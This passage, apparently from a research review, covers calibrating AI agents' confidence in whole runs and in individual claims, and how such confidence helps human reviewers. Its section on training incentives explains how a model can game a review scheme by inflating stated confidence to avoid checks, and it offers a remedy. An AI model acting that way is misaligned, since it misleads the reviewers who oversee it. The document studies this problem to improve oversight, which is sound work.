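All four models were overconfident late in their runs. Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints, but the pattern is the same in the larger samples. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth, a change that isn't visible in the pooled score of 0.125. A correction fitted to all checkpoints together reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

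The step number is informative in ALFWorld because successful runs usually finish early, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. For Qwen3.5-9B, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the stated forecasts. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so its failing runs tended to have higher forecasts than its successful ones. Recalibrating them reduced the TC-ECE to below 0.001 by giving nearly every checkpoint a forecast of about 0.11, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs.

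A fair baseline can use the number of steps taken so far but not the final length of the run, which nobody knows in advance. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly in 77% of the runs that finished in three steps and in 13% of those that reached the step limit. Adding the final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

Knowing how a model's confidence in individual steps is miscalibrated also isn't enough to predict how its forecasts for the whole task will be wrong. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident in its individual steps throughout, by 0.23 early and 0.31 late, but its late forecasts of success were much too high.

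### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent, built on the same model, predicted whether the first would succeed. It could read the code but not run it. It made these predictions before the work began, at three points during the run, and after reviewing the finished code.

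| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast at 25% / 50% / 75% of the run | Forecast after review | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% / 63% / 47% | 73% | 0.62 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% / 80% / 67% | 77% | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% / 37% / 17% | 61% | 0.64 / 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the agents tell good solutions from bad ones. Their forecasts made beforehand ranked the tasks slightly better for all three models, but with 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the agents from the task's difficulty.

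Confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones. This seems to conflict with the growing overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found, but the two experiments define "late" differently. By step 40 in ALFWorld, most of the successful runs have already ended, so the success rate among the rest is low. Kaddour and colleagues questioned every run at the same fractions of its length, so the success rate was the same at every checkpoint. A live monitor can't use checkpoints such as 75% completion, because a run's total length isn't known until it ends.

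Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, the code had to make a new book identifier available to users, and a one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the change a 25% chance.

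For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the new instruction lowered confidence by 0.11 on good solutions and 0.12 on bad ones, so it mostly just lowered all the forecasts. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, the rescaled forecasts were probably all fairly close to the average success rate of 35%. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad solutions, which would improve the ranking, but the sample is again too small to be sure.

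### Applying single-answer scores to whole runs

Researchers can use the usual ways of estimating confidence in an answer to estimate confidence in an agent's whole run. Oh and colleagues tried token probabilities and stated confidence, each averaged over the run, on τ²-bench tasks in retail and telecommunications. For GPT-4.1, the AUROCs were between 0.58 and 0.69. For Kimi K2.5 on retail tasks, they were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing.

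*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) made a broader comparison with five models, including GPT-4o mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. It used three sets of τ²-bench tasks (airline, retail and telecommunications) and one from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests the use of software tools. Each agent completed every task once, and the paper tested how well confidence scores predicted whether that run had succeeded. It used three more runs with random sampling to measure consistency.

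The consistency of an agent's runs can be measured in several ways. One is to check whether the closing messages agree, but these are only the agent's own reports of what it did. Three runs might all end with "Your flight has been changed" although none of them made the booking. A second measure compares the types of action in two runs, dividing the number they share by the number that appear in either. If one run searches, cancels and books while another only searches and cancels, the score is 2/3. This measure ignores the details of each action, so booking the wrong flight counts the same as booking the right one. A third measure uses a language model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

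| Score | Extra work per task | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 |
| Model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three more runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Judged agreement between outcomes | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.686 |

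These averages overstate how well the scores work, because they use the best version of each score for every combination of model and task set. The choice of version matters most for token probabilities. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecommunications tasks, averaging the action probabilities over the run gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using the first action alone gave 0.228. Of 240 results for token probabilities, 91 were below 0.5.

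Self-assessment worked well on BFCL, where P(True) had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85, but on airline tasks they ranged from 0.23 to 0.66. Judged agreement reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline tasks but fell to 0.342 for GPT-4o mini on telecommunications. GPT-4o mini solved only 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another. As with claims in a text, consistency is misleading when the same failure recurs. Many margins of error are wide, partly because there were only 50 airline tasks.

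The three extra runs are the main drawback, and they require a setting where the agent can safely repeat its actions. The benchmarks simulate the airline's database, so cancelling a ticket three more times does no harm. With a real airline, a developer would need a similar simulation. Resampling only the next action avoids this problem, but in a test on airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, its AUROC was at most 0.588.

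### Learning from finished runs

A developer with labelled runs can train a small model to predict success. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), summarises the token probabilities of a run in 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it was at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. Logistic regression turns the numbers into a probability of success. This simple model suits the task because labelled runs are expensive, and it was more stable than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs.

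On SimpleQA, a version that selects the most useful features had a calibration error of 0.068 and an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.121 and 0.655 for stated confidence. The next table shows how well it works on new kinds of task. In each pair, the first figure is for a calibrator trained on other tasks and the second is for one trained on the same kind of task as the test.

| Training data | Test | ECE, other / own | AUROC, other / own |
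|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 / 0.082 | 0.732 / 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.304 / 0.102 | 0.629 / 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 / 0.031 | 0.645 / 0.644 |
| Seven question sets combined | GAIA (tasks for general assistants) | 0.118 / 0.142 | 0.647 / 0.686 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the calibrator trained on multiple-choice questions ranked the runs as well as one trained on the exam itself, but its probabilities were off by 0.50 on average. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the combined calibrator's low calibration error on GAIA, the only one of the eight benchmarks in the agent-task category, but the calibrator's Brier score there was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get.

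Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested HTC separately on small coding agents and compared it with classifiers that read the model's hidden states. Three models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters solved tasks in Bash, SQL and Python in at most ten turns. The better classifier averages the hidden states from the end of each action in a run and predicts success from that average. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and it beat HTC in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Automatic tests determined whether each run succeeded, so a judge model's errors can't explain the result.

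The same experiment includes clear cases of confidence scores that were well calibrated but barely distinguished successes from failures. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks, a calibrated score based on average token probability had an ECE of only 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, where 0.5 is chance. Its Brier score was 0.230, almost exactly what it would have been if every task had been given a confidence of 35.6%, the agent's average success rate.

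The classifiers that Mammen and colleagues tested average over all the actions in a run, so the results show how well they identify failures after the run has ended. A system that has to stop a bad cancellation needs a score that works on unfinished runs. Data for developing such a score are scarce, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

### Reports written by research agents

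A research agent searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with citations. A reader can't tell from a single forecast that the task will succeed which claims in the report to trust. None of the agent studies above assigns confidences to the claims in a report. HotpotQA and GAIA involve looking things up, but their graders check only the final answer.

Claims in such reports can fail in ways that claims written from memory can't. Suppose a report says Mary Anning died in London and cites a museum's web page. The page may be wrong. The agent may have misread a page that says Lyme Regis. Or the page may not mention her death, in which case the model probably supplied the claim from memory.

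Checking the citation detects the last two failures but not the first. With S = 1 if the cited page supports the claim,

Pr(true) = Pr(S = 1) · Pr(true | S = 1) + Pr(S = 0) · Pr(true | S = 0).

Suppose that the cited pages support 90% of an agent's claims, that 95% of these supported claims are true, and that 40% of the unsupported claims are also true. Overall, 89.5% of the claims are true. A perfect citation check lets the system replace a flat confidence of 0.895 with 0.95 for supported claims and 0.40 for the others, which is much more useful to a reader. But 4.5% of all claims are false even though their sources support them, and these make up 43% of the false claims. The system would hide these errors if it presented every supported claim as true.

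Claims from the same source also tend to be wrong together. If ten claims come from one page, and there is a 5% chance that the page is about another person named Mary Anning, a confidence of 0.95 may be right for each claim. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance that all ten are true is also 95%, but multiplying the confidences as if the errors were independent gives 60%. Ten citations to that page, or to pages that copied from it, therefore provide little more support than one.

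Confidence scores that rely on the model itself are likely to miss a bad source. When the model copies "London" from a page, it can give the word a high token probability whether or not the page is right. Running the agent again may lead to the same page and the same claim. Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2026 study by Xuan and colleagues which found that tools for gathering evidence made agents overconfident, while tools for verification could reduce the problem. Even a separate verifier may use the same search engine and find the same faulty page. It would then label the agent's error as correct, and the agent's confidence scores would look better calibrated than they are.

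Reports also contain claims about what the agent didn't find, such as "no later source disputes the date". No single citation can support such a claim. Its reliability depends on which searches the agent ran, how many results it read and whether the tools worked. If a search tool fails and returns an empty list, the agent may report that no evidence exists. The finished report doesn't show the failure, so any confidence estimate for the claim has to use the search record.

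## What claim-level confidence offers people who oversee AI systems

Someone who has to approve a long report from an AI system can rarely check every claim in it. Claim-level confidence is meant to show reviewers where to look, so that the same amount of checking finds more errors. This works only if the serious errors are mostly among the low-confidence claims and reviewers use the confidence scores sensibly.

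### More output than people can check

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its 2026 figures, that length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model also fails half of the tasks at its measured length, and a reviewer may need hours to find out which ones it failed.

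A larger example is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026, reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced the results, and the average one took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The guide to the collection alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal verification, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

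OpenAI supplied computer-checkable versions of many proofs, written in Lean. It warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). About 42% of the main results have a Lean version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

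Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes that the company also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

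The Lean label works like a crude confidence score with two values. According to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, so a reviewer who concentrated on unverified results would have been looking at the group that contained all three. But that group includes more than half of the main results, and the label doesn't show which line of a proof to check. A good confidence score for each step would narrow the search much further.

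### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that an undetected error costs L and a check costs k. If a claim has a calibrated confidence c, leaving it unchecked costs (1 − c) · L on average. A check that always finds the error is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − c) · L > k, or equivalently c < 1 − k/L.

If letting an error through is 50 times as bad as having to do a check, a reviewer should check every claim with a confidence below 0.98. If checks find only half of the errors, the threshold falls to 0.96. Checking research-level proofs takes a lot of effort and can still miss errors. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the company's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

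Suppose a report has 100 claims, 60 with a 0.95 chance of being right and 40 with a 0.45 chance. On average, 25 claims are wrong, 3 of the safe ones and 22 of the doubtful ones. The table shows the expected total cost of checks and missed errors when a reviewer applies the rule using different confidences, assuming that each missed error costs 50 and that checks always find errors.

| Confidence shown for safe / doubtful claims | Total cost if a check costs 1 | Total cost if a check costs 10 |
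|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.45 (true probabilities) | 100 (check all) | 550 (check the 40 doubtful) |
| 0.75 / 0.75 | 100 (check all) | 1,000 (check all) |
| 0.99 / 0.90 | 190 (check the 40 doubtful) | 1,250 (check none) |

When checks take little effort, accurate confidences don't help, because every claim is worth checking anyway. They help when checks take more effort. The overconfident scores in the last row rank the claims correctly but lead the reviewer to check too little. When checks take a lot of effort, the reviewer would do better with the uninformative 0.75.

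Reviewers often don't have time to check every claim. If a reviewer can check only 40, checking the 40 least certain claims finds 22 of the 25 errors, while checking 40 at random finds 10. Only the ranking matters here, so the overconfident scores work as well as the true probabilities.

The advantage shrinks as the ranking gets worse. Suppose the scoring method flags 40 claims and the reviewer checks exactly those. For a score with only two levels, the AUROC is halfway between 0.5 and 1 if the share of errors flagged exceeds the share of correct claims flagged by 0.5, and more generally it is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares. With 25 errors and 75 correct claims, this gives

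errors found = 10 + 37.5 · (AUROC − 0.5).

| AUROC within the report | Errors found in 40 checks | Errors missed | Random checks needed to find as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 22 | 3 | 88 |
| 0.70 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 13.75 | 11.25 | 55 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.45 | 8.1 | 16.9 | 33 |

At 0.70, the scores still save the reviewer 30 checks. At 0.60, they save 15, which may not justify the work of extracting and scoring the claims. Amit and colleagues measured within-answer values of 0.45 to 0.7 for many models, a range that runs from slightly harmful to clearly useful.

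Resampling found most of the errors in the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues filtered, though it may do less well within a single report.

### Claims that matter more than others

Errors are rarely all equally harmful. If checks take about the same effort, a reviewer should start with the claims that have the highest expected loss, (1 − c) · L, where c is the confidence in a claim and L is the loss if it is wrong. These may not be the least certain claims. A drug dose with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 1,000 if wrong has an expected loss of 50, while a birthplace with a confidence of 0.45 and a loss of 10 if wrong has an expected loss of 5.5. The confidence gives only the first factor, so somebody has to estimate L. Buzzard's reading of the number theory manuscripts was partly this kind of selection, since only seven of the 30 seemed relevant to him.

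A claim that supports others also deserves higher priority. If each withdrawn manuscript had harmed the field equally, the sign error would have done three times as much harm as an error in a step that affected only one manuscript. Abbasli and colleagues list confidence for interdependent claims as an open problem. Without information about which claims depend on which, a list sorted by confidence could put a fairly safe step that supports three papers far below a doubtful remark that supports nothing.

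In agent work, a low chance of success doesn't always mean that a reviewer can help. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters is whether acting differently at this point would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail. They call this the *intervention advantage*. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of rebooking a flight because almost every Tuesday flight is full. Another has an 80% chance, which a reviewer could raise to 95% by stopping it from cancelling the old ticket too early. A reviewer with time for only one should look at the second, although it is already much more likely to succeed.

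### Errors stated with confidence

When a reviewer checks only the doubtful claims, the errors that remain are all in high-confidence claims, and they may include the most harmful ones. In the example, all three expected remaining errors are among claims with a confidence of 0.95. If two of them cause a loss of 50 each and the third causes a loss of 2,000, the 40 checks prevent a loss of 1,100 and leave a loss of 2,100.

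Several findings suggest that models will make some mistakes confidently. They can repeat a learned falsehood in every sample, accept a false premise in a question, or remain sure of success late in a failing run. People who work closely with the models can share this confidence. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI made ten attempts in the First Proof challenge and had been confident in one that later proved incorrect. After expert feedback, the company considered at least five of the ten likely to be correct.

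A second AI system can help catch false claims only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two systems each miss 20% of false claims independently, both miss 4% of them. If they learned the same misconceptions from the same data, they can both miss as many as 20%, in which case the second system adds nothing. Their agreement would look equally reassuring either way. Abbasli and colleagues conclude from their results on false premises that confidence alone is not enough in such cases and that a system also needs outside evidence or active cross-examination.

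Even a formal check may not verify the text it is published with. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean verification. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean code didn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The verification therefore gives strong grounds to believe the problem is solved, but much weaker grounds to trust a particular line in the paper. Claim-level confidence could have a similar mismatch if an extractor rewrites a claim before scoring it and the reader sees the original sentence.

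A reviewer who never checks high-confidence claims could approve hundreds of reports without learning that those claims were often wrong. Checking some of them at random partly solves this problem. If the reviewer uses 10 of the 40 checks on randomly chosen high-confidence claims, the expected number of errors found falls from 22 to 17, but the reviewer gets evidence about whether claims given 0.95 confidence are correct 95% of the time. Ten checks provide little evidence, but over five such reports the reviewer would expect 2.5 errors among 50 claims if the confidence is calibrated, and 10 if the true accuracy is only 80%.

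### How people read a model's confidence

Reviewers also have their own impression of how reliable a text is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares that impression with the models' confidence. Participants saw multiple-choice and short-answer questions with a model's answers and explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The paper distinguishes two gaps. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people and models separate right answers from wrong ones.

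People generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers, according to a summary from UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. A model's estimate of its own uncertainty is therefore of little use to readers if the text doesn't express it.

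Reviewers who overestimate accuracy check too few claims. Suppose an error costs $50 and a check costs $10, so a reviewer should check any claim with less than an 80% chance of being right. A reviewer who gives a claim an 85% chance when such claims are right only 70% of the time will accept it, at an average loss of $15, although a check would have cost $10. Long reports are especially worrying because a detailed argument may reassure readers without being any more reliable.

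Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge single answers, not to divide limited checking time among the claims in a report. Band and colleagues' readers worked from whole paragraphs but had to set aside their own knowledge, which an expert reviewer should use. Neither study shows how many more errors reviewers would find with a number beside every claim. Reviewers might also read claims marked 0.95 less carefully than they would without the numbers, and could then miss some errors that an attentive expert would have noticed.

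### Training that rewards sounding certain

If developers train a model on ratings from people who prefer confident or longer answers, the model can get better ratings by sounding certain or writing more, whether or not it is right. Its stated confidence would then partly reflect what raters like.

Checking only low-confidence claims can produce a similar incentive. Suppose a reviewer checks every claim below 0.90 and a random 10% of the rest, and each error found lowers the model's training reward by one point. For a claim with a 45% chance of being right, stating 0.45 brings an expected penalty of 0.55. Stating 0.95 brings an expected penalty of only 0.055, because the reviewer checks just one in ten of the confident claims. To remove this advantage, each error found among the confident claims would have to lower the reward by more than ten points. In general, if the reviewer checks a share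 a of the confident claims, the penalty for an error among them has to be more than 1/a times the penalty for an error among the rest.

A cleaner solution is to choose the claims used for training at random, regardless of their stated confidence, and score the confidences with the Brier score. Inflating a claim's confidence then doesn't change its chance of being scored, so the model does best on average by stating the true probability. Reviewers can still check doubtful claims to correct the report, as long as the results don't affect the reward. The incentive still depends on accurate labels, because if the checker consistently misses certain kinds of errors, the model would learn to be confident about them.

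### What a list of claims leaves out

Claim-level confidence scores don't cover what a report or reasoning trace leaves out. Suppose a report recommends a drug and supports the recommendation with ten true claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence above 0.95, but omits a dangerous interaction with another medicine the patient takes. Every claim would pass review, but the recommendation would still be wrong. A reviewer can ask the system to add the claim that there are no other relevant interactions and state its confidence in that claim. But the reviewer has to know what to ask about, and models can be badly overconfident that a list is complete, as Guan and colleagues found with timetables and sums.

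OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for its mathematical release but didn't publish the thousands that the model failed to solve. Sutherland argues that it should, and doing so would help readers judge the successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model really solves 300 of the 4,000 problems, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it writes a wrong proof convincing enough to be included. Then 74 of the 374 published results, or about 20%, are wrong. If the model had attempted only 600 problems and solved the same 300, the same 2% would add six wrong proofs. A reader who sees only the finished manuscripts can't tell which case applies, however carefully each one is written.

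### Support and doubt among researchers

Kadavath and colleagues had already named calibrated confidence in long dialogue as a goal. Abbasli and colleagues argue that confidence for each claim helps oversight because a system can then accept the claim, reject it, look for evidence or pass it to a person. They tested calibration and ranking on question sets, so the benefit to people making those decisions remains an inference.

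Lin and colleagues think people must know when to trust an agent before they can deploy it safely. But they doubt that the agent's own confidence is enough, because a model can't estimate the uncertainty that comes from tools and changing environments by introspection. They want evaluations to measure whether confidence improves decisions, since a score can correlate with success without helping people decide when to step in.

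Some of the mathematicians who responded to OpenAI's release emphasised verification. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have begun by announcing the manuscripts verified in Lean, given the scepticism about AI in his field. He wasn't surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. A formal check is much stronger evidence than a model's confidence, although mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim and whether the result matters. No such check exists for a medical report or a legal argument, so reviewers have to use whatever signals they have to decide which claims to investigate.
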